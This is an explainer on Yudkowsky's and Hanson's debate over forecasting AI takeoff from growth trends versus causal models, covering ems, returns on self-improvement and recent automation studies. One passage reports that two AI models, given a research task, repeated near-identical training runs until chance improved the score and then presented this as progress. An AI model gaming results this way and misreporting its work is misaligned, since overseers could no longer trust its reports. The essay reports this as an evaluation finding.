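# Eliezer Yudkowsky's critique of outside views and economic trends in forecasting AI takeoff

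## The outside view and Robin Hanson's forecast from past growth

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, believes that past economic growth is a useful guide to how fast advanced AI will arrive and spread. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued since 2008 that it is a poor guide, because AI would change the process that produced the growth. They first debated this at length on a shared blog in late 2008, and MIRI republished the posts in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

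Hanson and Yudkowsky are both trying to forecast *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is "hard" or "fast" if it happens too quickly for the economy to adjust. The idea owes a lot to the statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 paper, which Yudkowsky (2013) quotes at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". His definition doesn't specify how fast the process would be, so it could take a weekend or a century.

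### Forecasting from similar cases

The method Hanson used comes from psychology. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo contrasted two ways of making a forecast. A forecaster who takes the *inside view* considers the plan, the obstacles, and the likely course of events in the case at hand. The *outside view* ignores those details and uses the outcomes of similar cases, called the *reference class*. Kahneman and Lovallo argued that decision makers tend to be too optimistic because they treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

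In the standard example, the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked one group of people to describe exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. According to Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy*, this group expected on average to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, asked only for a finishing date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so the detailed planning only made the forecast less accurate.

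This shows the harm of detail more than the value of a track record, since it compares two kinds of guess about the future. Another result in the same essay bears more directly on track records. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and actually finished one day before. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they also said one day before, so their own experience would have given them an accurate forecast if they had used it. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) found the same habit across academic and everyday tasks. People predict from their plans and explain away past delays as irrelevant.

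One reader, commenting under *Planning Fallacy*, objected that a deadline forces students to finish, so their record may reflect the deadline more than how long an essay takes. Thinking about a task in detail also does not always make estimates more optimistic. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* describes an experiment in which Justin Kruger and Matt Evans had some people list everyone they meant to buy gifts for before estimating their Christmas shopping. Kruger and Evans expected the list to lengthen the estimates by reminding people of work they would otherwise forget, and the results supported this.

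Kahneman made a modest claim for the outside view, writing in the McKinsey Quarterly that it indicates "where the ballpark is" if the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. Specific facts can then move the estimate. For example, someone guessing a woman's height should start from the average for women in her city, then raise the guess on learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team. The reference class is easy to find for building projects, because there are many past projects to compare. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg assembled a database of major projects, and *The outside view*, a chapter on the method, reports from this work that planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%. It is much less clear which reference class to use for machines as capable as people.

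### The growth modes

Hanson's answer was to look at the whole history of growth. "Outside View of Singularity", a blog post from June 2008, describes that history as long stretches of steady growth broken by rare jumps to a faster rate. Each stretch is a *growth mode*, an era in which the economy (or, before there was one, some other measure of progress) doubles at a roughly steady rate. Hanson uses "singularity" to mean a switch from one mode to the next. This change in growth rates is different from Good's intelligence explosion, though one might cause the other.

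Hanson's statistical work on this is in a 1998 paper. *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* fits curves to estimates of world product, the total value of what humanity produces, over two million years. A sum of four exponentials fits the series well, as does a combination of three growth modes (hunting, farming and industry). Hanson's popular articles give rounder numbers and add an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains.

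| Growth mode | Began about | Doubling time | Speedup over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million years ago | 34 million years | – |
| Humans as hunters | 2 million years ago | 225,000 years | 150 times |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years, heading for 6 | 60 times, heading for 150 |

The dates come from the 2008 post. The hunters' doubling time and the factor of 150 over animal brains come from a passage by Hanson quoted in the blog post *The Singularity and economic history* (2011), and multiplying the two gives the 34 million years. The 900 and 15 years come from *Economics of the Singularity*, Hanson's 2008 article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The six comes from Hanson's argument in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that the changeover from farming to industry is still going on, and that the industrial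 economy is slowly approaching a "real" doubling time of about six years.

Hanson then assumes that the next speedup will be about as large as the earlier ones and divides the present doubling time by it. In a passage of the IEEE Spectrum article that *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008) reproduces, he put the past speedups at between 60 and 250 times. A doubling time of fifteen years, or about 5,500 days, would therefore fall to between roughly 22 and 91 days. A doubling time of six years would fall to between about 9 and 37 days. *Phase Shifts*, an essay on Hanson's idea, uses a six-year doubling time and speedups of 150 to 300 times, and gets a week or two.

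This goes some way to explaining why different figures circulate under Hanson's name:

- The abstract of the 1998 paper has a doubling time "measured in days, not years", and says the data suggest this only weakly.
- The 2008 blog post has a week to a month.
- Yudkowsky, citing the 1998 paper, has a month to a year, which is a good deal slower than the paper's own abstract. Yudkowsky also credits a separate 1998 paper of Hanson's, on machine intelligence, with a doubling time on the order of months, and the longer figure may owe something to that one.

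Even the slowest of these would be an enormous change from fifteen years.

The same series gives a rough date for the next transition. In the 1998 paper, each growth mode multiplied world product by a few hundred, which is eight or nine doublings, before the next one took over. At fifteen years per doubling, that takes about 130 years. The industrial mode has already lasted 200 years, though its early growth was slower. Hanson concluded in 2008 that a new transition was perhaps overdue, that it would be substantially overdue in a century, and that it would take a few years at most once it began.

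The table contains only three speedups, and the first compares brain sizes with economic output, which are not obviously the same kind of thing. The prehistoric numbers are also very poor. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, one modeller of long-run growth doubted that elaborate mathematics gets more out of such data than verbal argument does. A study from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy treats the same numbers as one continuous acceleration, in which the economy has on average doubled faster the bigger it has become. World output reached $74 trillion in 2019, twice its level in 2000, whereas early doublings must have taken millennia. On that reading, the industrial revolution was a point on a curve, and there is no reason to expect the next change to be a jump of 60 or 250 times. A forecaster who relies only on past growth therefore still has to decide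 whether it was a series of jumps or a continuous acceleration.

Hanson acknowledges all of this. The conclusion of the growth paper, which Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky quotes in *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, depends on growth coming in exponential modes and on the next transition resembling earlier ones. When Yudkowsky asked how surprising it would be if the series failed to continue, Hanson put the chance between a quarter and a half.

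### An economy of copied minds

Hanson suggests a cause that could make an economy double every few weeks, which the growth trend alone doesn't explain. His candidate is the whole-brain emulation, or *em*, a scan of a particular human brain detailed enough that a computer running it behaves as that person would. Today investors can build more machines quickly, but new workers take about twenty years to raise and train. Ems would remove that limit, because anyone with a computer could run a copy of a skilled worker on it. These workers would help to make more computers, which would run more workers, and the economy could grow about as fast as it could build hardware. Unlike Good's mechanism, Hanson's doesn't require a mind cleverer than the cleverest human.

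In "Emulations Go Foom", a November 2008 post, Hanson described a scenario for the arrival of brain emulations, or "ems" ("foom" is the debaters' slang for very rapid self-improvement). Nobody funds an attempt with a 1% chance of success while it costs a trillion dollars. When the price falls below a billion, dozens of groups try, and most fail within a decade. Eventually one produces an em that is sane and cooperative but too expensive to be of much use. Its makers cut costs through a few big insights and many small ones, and they start selling once the em is cheaper than some profession's wages. Regulators and customers take months or years to accept it. The em economy then settles into a faster growth rate, as the economy did after farming and after industry.

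In Hanson's scenario, nobody takes over the world. He could not see how the leading project would be much more than a year ahead, because there are probably not many different ways to emulate a brain and because information leaks. Leaks are central to his argument. Life gained a vast lead over non-life, and humans over other animals, because the losers could not copy the winners' innovations. Farmers and industrialists had far smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. Hanson expected machine intelligence to follow the pattern of farming and industry.

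Hanson argued that if any small group could improve its own tools until it got ahead of everyone else, it would have been the team led by the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

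I think the weakest joint in the story is the loyalty of the copies.

Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the debate, argued that the first successful project could copy a few experts who shared its aims and get millions of skilled workers who all wanted the same thing, which would make copying an easy way to build a cartel. Hanson replied that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and that a project seeking profit would choose whom to scan based on sanity and earning power rather than loyalty. Growth statistics can't settle this disagreement because they don't measure how long copies of one person would keep agreeing.

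### Which evidence counts

In November 2008, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and would more likely than not appear within a century. Their largest disagreement was over whether a single AI, written by programmers rather than copied from a brain, would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of this below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up, most likely because of ems (brain emulations), while Yudkowsky focused on one system improving its own design.

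Hanson thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed because they trusted different concepts. Every forecast ignores most details and keeps a few, and which ones to keep depends on the purpose. For example, someone working out how hard a hammer hits needs its length and the mass of its head, while someone judging it as wall art needs its texture and colour. Hanson preferred the concepts of growth economics because thousands of researchers had tested them for decades on real economies. Yudkowsky's concepts, which treat intelligence as a process of search and optimisation, had no such history of use.

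In "Test Near, Apply Far", a December 2008 post, Hanson turned this preference into a rule that a new abstraction must work on familiar cases before anyone relies on it for distant ones. Companies sometimes asked Hanson whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the far future. Hanson said yes, but told them to test the markets first on many questions that would resolve soon and for which other forecasts were available for comparison. Likewise, a physicist who proposes a new kind of matter to fill the voids between galaxies should first look for some of it nearby. Hanson's reason was that new theories are "way too easy" to generate, and the bad ones are hard to detect in a distant domain.

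Yudkowsky exposed a weakness in the rule when he asked how it would have handled the arrival of human intelligence, using only ideas that someone could have tested beforehand. Hanson acknowledged that some observers of the Earth before humans might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job.

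## The 2013 argument that growth trends break when their causes change

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky answered Hanson with an argument that economists use against relying on trends. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. It seemed that governments could lower unemployment a bit by accepting a bit more inflation. But the data came from a period when the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When it stopped trying, to push unemployment even lower, employers and workers began to plan for continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. By 1976 the United States had a growing problem with high inflation and high unemployment together.

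In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical pattern can fail when the policy or behaviour behind it changes. A forecaster therefore needs to know the pattern's *microfoundations*, the underlying causes that stay the same when the policy changes. Yudkowsky applied this argument, now known as the *Lucas critique*, to growth. Farmers, factory owners and chip designers all had brains of about the same size and design. None of them could spend the profits of an invention on a bigger or faster brain, but an AI could. A trend that human brains produced is therefore weak evidence about what happens once the brains themselves improve.

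### Moore's law with faster engineers

Yudkowsky met the futurist Ray Kurzweil in 2001 and asked about a chart of Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every eighteen months. The chart showed a $1,000 computer matching a human brain, then a thousand human brains, then a billion, at a steady pace. Yudkowsky asked whether the pace would stay the same once there were minds with a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that such minds were what would keep the trend going. He seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as their designers got smarter. Yudkowsky adds that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may have changed his mind since.

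Yudkowsky thinks the pace of chip progress depends on how hard the next chip is to design and how good the engineers are. Suppose human researchers, who think at a constant speed, double the speed of computers every 18 months. If they were replaced by researchers who run on the computers they design, the first doubling would still take 18 months. The researchers would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take 9 months, and the one after that 4.5. The infinite series adds up to 36 months, at which point computers would be infinitely fast.

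The same argument can be written as an equation. Let y be the amount of thinking time the researchers have had, in units that make computer speed equal to e^y. The researchers think at the speed of the computers, so y' = e^y. The solution is y = −log(c − t), where t is ordinary time and the constant c depends on the starting point. Computer speed is then 1/(c − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches c. For an 18-month doubling time, c is about 26 months. This is less than 36 months because the researchers now speed up continuously instead of waiting for each doubling.

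Yudkowsky doesn't believe either date, and doubts that the real curve would have this shape before it hit physical limits. He uses the example only to argue that chip design should go faster than the old trend once the designers speed up too.

A sceptic could object that anyone can count transistors, whereas "difficulty" and "knowledge" are invented quantities that nobody has measured. Yudkowsky answers with an extreme case. Signals in neurons travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so physics seems to allow minds that think a million times faster than ours. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and the span from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing would take them about 21 hours. It would be strange if they still needed eighteen months to develop the next chip. This is a good reply to someone who thinks Moore's law depends on calendar time, but it doesn't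 show how much faster progress would be, because fast thinkers might still have to wait for slow factories and experiments.

The example also assumes a constant research workforce, but Yudkowsky himself lists Intel's exponentially growing investment of researcher-hours and money among the relevant facts. Some of the growth described by Moore's law therefore came from extra effort, though computing power grew faster than the investment.

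### The Chicago pile

Yudkowsky illustrates what it means to know the causes with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. The reaction depends on k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next round of fissions. It dies away when k is below 1 and grows exponentially when k is above 1.

On December 2, 1942, Enrico Fermi had a control rod pulled out six inches at a time. Each time, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the count would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Someone who had only the graph would have expected the count to level off again.

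At that point k was 1.0006. The growth was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons are "delayed", meaning they come from the later breakdown of fission products. For the "prompt" neutrons alone, which fission releases at once, k was 0.9946. If k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and Fermi's 28 minutes of growth would have taken about a second and a half.

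Yudkowsky says outright that he isn't arguing that minds are like uranium. He uses k as shorthand for the *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much further improvement a mind gains by using its ability to improve itself or its successors. The time each round takes matters as much as the return. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour, reinvested hourly, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that returns 100-fold in a year. For AI, rewriting software brings improvements quickly, while building chip factories brings them after a delay. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that developers can put an improved system back to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually has to wait for years of manufacturing and construction.

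Yudkowsky describes three possible worlds:

- **k below 1, the "fizzle".** Each further gain in ability costs exponentially more computing power. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one.
- **k slightly above 1, the "combustion".** AI joins a world economy that already grows by reinvesting, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky took this to be roughly Hanson's view.
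- **k well above 1 for prompt improvements, the "explosion".** One system improves its own software, or gets hold of more existing hardware, and pulls far ahead before anyone has built a new chip factory.

Computer chess gives the fizzle some support, since exponentially more computing power buys only a steady rise in a program's rating. But better algorithms also raise ratings. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the machine that played Garry Kasparov, while using a fifth of the computing power.

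### What human evolution suggests about k

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a large k is the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but only about 1.8 million to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. If intelligence got steeply harder to improve, the second step should have taken much longer than the first. The two steps needn't be equal gains in ability. Yudkowsky anticipates this objection and points to the record of tools, campfires and brain size, which he reads as steady or slightly accelerating progress.

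Yudkowsky also uses brain size to argue that better-organised brains must have made extra brain tissue more worth having. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed it to do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour using less energy, and the brain would shrink. Instead, hominid brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky admits that this shows the direction of the effect but very little about its size.

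Yudkowsky thinks it likely that selection for intelligence grew stronger as competition among early humans came to depend more on brains, but he argues from population genetics that this can't have masked steeply diminishing returns. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. For a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000, that is a 6% chance and 768 generations. If each improvement had brought only a tiny advantage, nearly all would have disappeared before spreading.

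The weak point is that fitness is not the same as ability. Yudkowsky acknowledges that if people preferred mates who seemed even slightly cleverer, tiny improvements in thinking could have led to many more offspring. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, later answered that evolution had hardly been selecting for technological ability before humans appeared.

Natural selection did not get better at designing brains as brains improved, whereas a self-improving AI would get better at designing AI. This leads to an intelligence explosion only if improvements are no harder for engineers to find than they were for evolution. Yudkowsky expects them to be easier, because engineers can plan ahead. Evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times, since a partly formed wheel is no use to an animal.

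### Reference class tennis

Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing about reference classes since at least October 2005. On a mailing list that month, Yudkowsky wrote that an outside view needs data close to independent and identically distributed, like repeated draws from one unchanging process, so there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. Hanson (2005) disagreed in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, arguing that one could collect past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and see how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected in the same thread that if the reference class isn't immediately obvious, you can't make one up and call the result an outside view.

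Yudkowsky (2010) called this kind of dispute *reference class tennis* in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. A blogger called taw had put the intelligence explosion in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world", with a success rate of 0%. Hanson had put it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design, two changes in the process that produces designs. Whatever happened, one of them could say afterwards that it had obviously belonged to their class.

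The 2013 paper develops this into a case against using reference classes for AI at all. The outside view works well for Christmas shopping because this year's shopping is about as similar to last year's as earlier years were to each other. Self-improving AI, however, differs from farming and industry more than farming and industry differ from each other. One sign that a gap is too wide for the method is that everyone finds a different reference class "obvious", and Yudkowsky sees no way to settle that disagreement. He admits that people also disagree about causes, but they can at least break a causal story into parts and check the parts against evidence. He also objects that the outside view's answers are too precise, because nobody should be able to know that the next growth mode will have a doubling time of between a month and a year.

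The complaint about precision is the least convincing of these. Yudkowsky himself notes that "I don't know, so you can't know either" is a suspicious kind of argument, and Hanson had already conceded that his series might well not continue.

In the comments under *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson said it was unfair to describe him as trying to end the discussion, since he had spent much time on Yudkowsky's arguments as well as on his own projection. He saw inside and outside views as ends of a continuum. As in 2008, he wanted tested concepts, and he asked how other people who had relied on "intelligence" and "self-improving" had fared.

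They had a similar exchange over Hanson's model of an economy of ems, in which growth comes from running more copies of human minds. Yudkowsky thought that faster, larger and above all better-designed minds would matter much more than extra ones, since no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work. Hanson replied, in a comment that Yudkowsky printed as a footnote, that leaving these factors out of a formal model didn't mean he thought them negligible, and that it is "usually impossible" to build a model that includes everything important. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that the missing factors would all increase growth, so Hanson's estimates would be predictably too low. That conclusion holds only if the model leaves out nothing that would slow growth.

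Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to scarce data, and that curves nobody can observe directly leave a lot of room for error, but he denied that this made reference classes any better. He wanted each side to write down its beliefs as return curves, which map investment to improvement, and to state which curves history had already ruled out. When he announced the paper in *New report*, he said he hoped economists would take up the problem.

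### What the return curves look like now

Tom Davidson's 2023 model was an early formal treatment of takeoff. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Davidson starts from estimates of the computation needed to train very capable AI, then uses a model of economic growth to forecast how long it will take to get from AI that can automate 20% of human cognitive labour to AI that can automate nearly all of it.

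The models since then mostly share one equation. Let A be the level of AI technology and R the research effort:

growth in A per year = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If β is above 0, ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. Suppose AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that research effort rises with the technology, as A^η. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λη−β), and it keeps rising if the return r = λη/β is above 1. If r is below 1, each advance adds too little research effort to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and growth slows.

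Yudkowsky's chip-designer example is the special case in which λ and η are 1 and β is 0, so ideas never get harder to find. An explosion can also occur under less generous assumptions. A modeller can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Yudkowsky's remark that computing power had grown faster than Intel's investment is in effect a rough estimate that r was above 1 for chips.

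For AI software, r seems to be very close to 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits progress into efficiency, which is how much research an AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already do, and capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. An explosion requires the returns on both to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only humans can do limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and the return on capability at 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion follows in 49% of the simulations.

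The speed of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined, and existing estimates of that speed differ by a factor of about ten. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress, but occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli also rejects the standard assumption that enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one, a position close to Yudkowsky's point about chimpanzees.

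These estimates leave out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it can, an explosion depends on a condition much like r > 1. If it can't, a software explosion would require ideas to lead to further ideas so fast that even a constant number of human researchers would be enough to cause one, which the paper calls fairly implausible. The data are inconclusive. Labour and computing power appear to be substitutes in the baseline estimate, but when the estimate accounts for experiments at the scale of the largest models, labour can hardly replace computing power at all.

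Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough. By their criterion, a 1% improvement in algorithms must raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, counting both the direct effect and the help from more capable AI. They calculate that this would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents came out, and is rising. This is compatible with Tadepalli's near-even odds, which concern where the trends lead rather than where things stand today.

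*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) provides more direct evidence of how much research AI can do. The research group Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, without internet access, to invent a training technique. It compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote up the results as progress. Two newer models still didn't fully match the human method, though they had probably seen the paper describing it in training.

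*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and warns that most benchmarks cover only narrow tasks with easily checked answers. Epoch's test used a single invention, so it can't show much about AI research in general. It also measures how much research AI can do now, whereas r depends on how quickly that changes. Owen and Bye think AI's research ability is changing fast, and that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) agree that the change is fast and add that these abilities are getting harder to measure. That is a problem for Tadepalli's capability estimate, which relies on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete.

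## Humility, base rates and brain-based timelines, 2017 to 2021

In 2013, Yudkowsky argued that forecasters should trust a model of causes over a track record. An obvious objection is that most people who do this turn out wrong, and feel just as sure as the few who turn out right. Yudkowsky answered this objection in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). In it, he attacks what he calls *modest epistemology*, the view that you should give your own reasoning little weight against experts, peers or base rates (how often something has happened in similar cases).

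### The case against modesty

The book's first example comes from a footnote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Yudkowsky had refused to use Japan as an example of growth in an advanced economy because he thought the Bank of Japan was creating far too little money. A friend asked how a non-economist could know that.

Yudkowsky answered by looking at incentives. Anyone who notices that a share price is wrong can make a fortune by trading on it, and the trading corrects the price. An amateur who thinks he has spotted such an error is therefore almost certainly mistaken. But nobody could get rich by correcting the Bank of Japan, and its governors earned no bonus when the economy grew. An outsider therefore had no strong reason to expect the governors to be right, and could reasonably side with the economics bloggers who said they were wrong.

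The chapter "Blind Empiricism" is about people who learn of the outside view and then stop thinking about causes. One startup founder, whose product Yudkowsky disguises as "Snowshoes", expected his company to grow no larger than the average company in a related industry, "Flippers". Yudkowsky pointed out that people used Flippers for something quite different, and asked how many people would be better off with the new Snowshoes. The founder thought this sounded too much like fantasy. Where the outside view doesn't fit, Yudkowsky wants people to form a theory, use it to predict results, and drop the theory if the predictions fail.

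There is also a mathematical argument for modesty. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners with the same prior beliefs can't have common knowledge that they disagree. If two such people still disagree after fully hearing each other out, at least one has made a mistake. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but denies that it implies people should average their opinions. Aumann's reasoners agree because each uses all the evidence, including evidence about who reasons well, which a modest reasoner discards. If everyone who claims unusual ability had to assume the average reliability of people who make such claims, the first superintelligent machine would have to conclude that it was delusional.

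Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally reliable person. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges who know each other's reasons, and Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak while Beatrice is 40% sure. A bystander would do best to say 60%, and Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say the same. Adam's 80% already reflects his reasons, so he would count them twice if he leaned back towards his own view. Lewis asks anyone who has found a flaw in the experts, "How are you better?", because an amateur may well share the experts' biases and know less.

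Averaging people's guesses helps most when they make different mistakes. Lewis's explanation of why crowds beat individuals assumes that guesses are scattered around the true value. If everyone uses the same faulty method, the average will be wrong too, and Yudkowsky came to believe roughly this about AI forecasts.

In his *Book review*, Peter McCluskey says Yudkowsky "goes a bit overboard" in attacking the outside view. He cites Philip Tetlock, who reports that unusually accurate forecasters look for comparison classes even when an event seems unique. Tetlock also advises balancing the inside and outside views, which Yudkowsky tends to treat as rivals.

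The Bank of Japan example has not held up well. In 2013 a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply, and Yudkowsky wrote that real growth of 2.3% followed a trend of falling output. But Japan's real output had not been falling, apart from the slump after the 2008 financial crisis, and its growth shows no clear break in 2013. The bank also failed to reach Kuroda's 2% inflation target, which *Rethinking Japan's Deflation Trap* examines, and sustained inflation didn't come until about 2022.

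The policy may still have helped, since unemployment fell well below its level in the boom of the mid-2000s. Yudkowsky could have been right about the bank, but he treated an inconclusive test as a success. His point about incentives still holds, but his confidence that a careful outsider can tell which critics are right seems less justified, because this was his lead example.

### Counting the brain's operations

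In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) used the same argument against forecasts that compare computers with brains. The essay is mostly an imaginary conversation, so he wrote his opponents' lines as well as his own.

The first opponent is the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he used the retina to estimate that the whole brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, so he expected human-level AI around then. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, close to his forecast, but human-level AI did not follow.

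Yudkowsky's explanation is that the date depends on three things:

- the computing power available, which rises steadily and is easy to graph;
- what people know about building minds, which also grows, but which nobody knows how to measure;
- the computing power needed to build AI at each level of knowledge, about which people know almost nothing.

AI arrives when the available computing power, which is rising, reaches the amount AI requires, which is falling. Moravec had graphed only the available power. Yudkowsky compares this to his joke that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if that were exactly true, nobody could work out the date without knowing the IQ needed today.

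A character called Humbali then interrupts. Humbali is a cousin of Pat Modesto, who spoke for modesty in the 2017 book. Humbali admits that Moravec may be wrong, but thinks a humble forecaster with no better estimate should treat 2010 as a base rate and put a wide range of dates around it. Yudkowsky replies that a base rate has to come from similar cases, and that engineers designing an AI are too unlike evolution producing a brain. Once Moravec's estimate has failed, Humbali picks another biological number and centres the range on that.

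Humbali later argues that because Yudkowsky expects AI sooner than Open Philanthropy does, he puts more probability on each of the coming years, and that being less sure would mean spreading it out, which would make his forecast later. Yudkowsky replies that uncertainty alone doesn't determine whether a forecast should move earlier or later. He gives the example of a forecast centred 50,000 years from now. It is far more spread out than Humbali's, yet it implies about a 99% chance of no human-level AI in the next thousand years, which even Humbali finds overconfident.

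Humbali does not fairly represent Lewis. Lewis would ask what the relevant experts think and, if they disagreed, would have little confidence in any answer. His approach gives no special status to a number based on the brain.

Yudkowsky also remembers an estimate from the internet in about 2006. Someone had added up all the computation in animal brains before modern humans appeared, got something like 10^43 operations, and concluded that AI was a long way off. The estimate accounted for the computation needed to create a mind, whereas Moravec had counted only the computation needed to run one. Yudkowsky thought the figure absurdly high even at the time. He reasoned that people would repeat evolution only if they had no idea how to design a mind, and that they were bound to learn something about it before they had that much computing power.

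Yudkowsky's general objection to such comparisons is an analogy with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that chips and neurons use energy differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people accept the comparison only because they know less about that difference.

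Karnofsky, of Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take watts seriously too if they behaved as computation does. AI systems improve in a regular way as they get more computation, and they had begun to succeed at vision and speech when their computation came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. A commenter under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* argued, without comparing AI to the brain, that forecasters should pay most attention to computing power because it had grown by many orders of magnitude and the labour going into AI by only a few.

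### Cotra's report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, drafted a report on when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Ahuja and Schmidt, who later re-examined the evolutionary part of the report, count six biological frameworks behind this estimate. Cotra weighted the frameworks, then projected spending, chip prices and algorithms forward to estimate when someone could afford the training. Scott Alexander (2022) reports in *Biological Anchors* that this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

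Yudkowsky thought this repeated Moravec's mistake with a different quantity. He also pointed out that 2050 was thirty years away, and cited a law he credits to Charles Platt, that every forecast puts AI thirty years away.

Platt's law is a weak objection. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years, adding that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. If superhuman intelligence arrives in 2030, his thirty-year forecast will have been off by only seven years. Karnofsky likewise thought that Moravec's date looked impressive compared with the usual view that AI was nowhere close.

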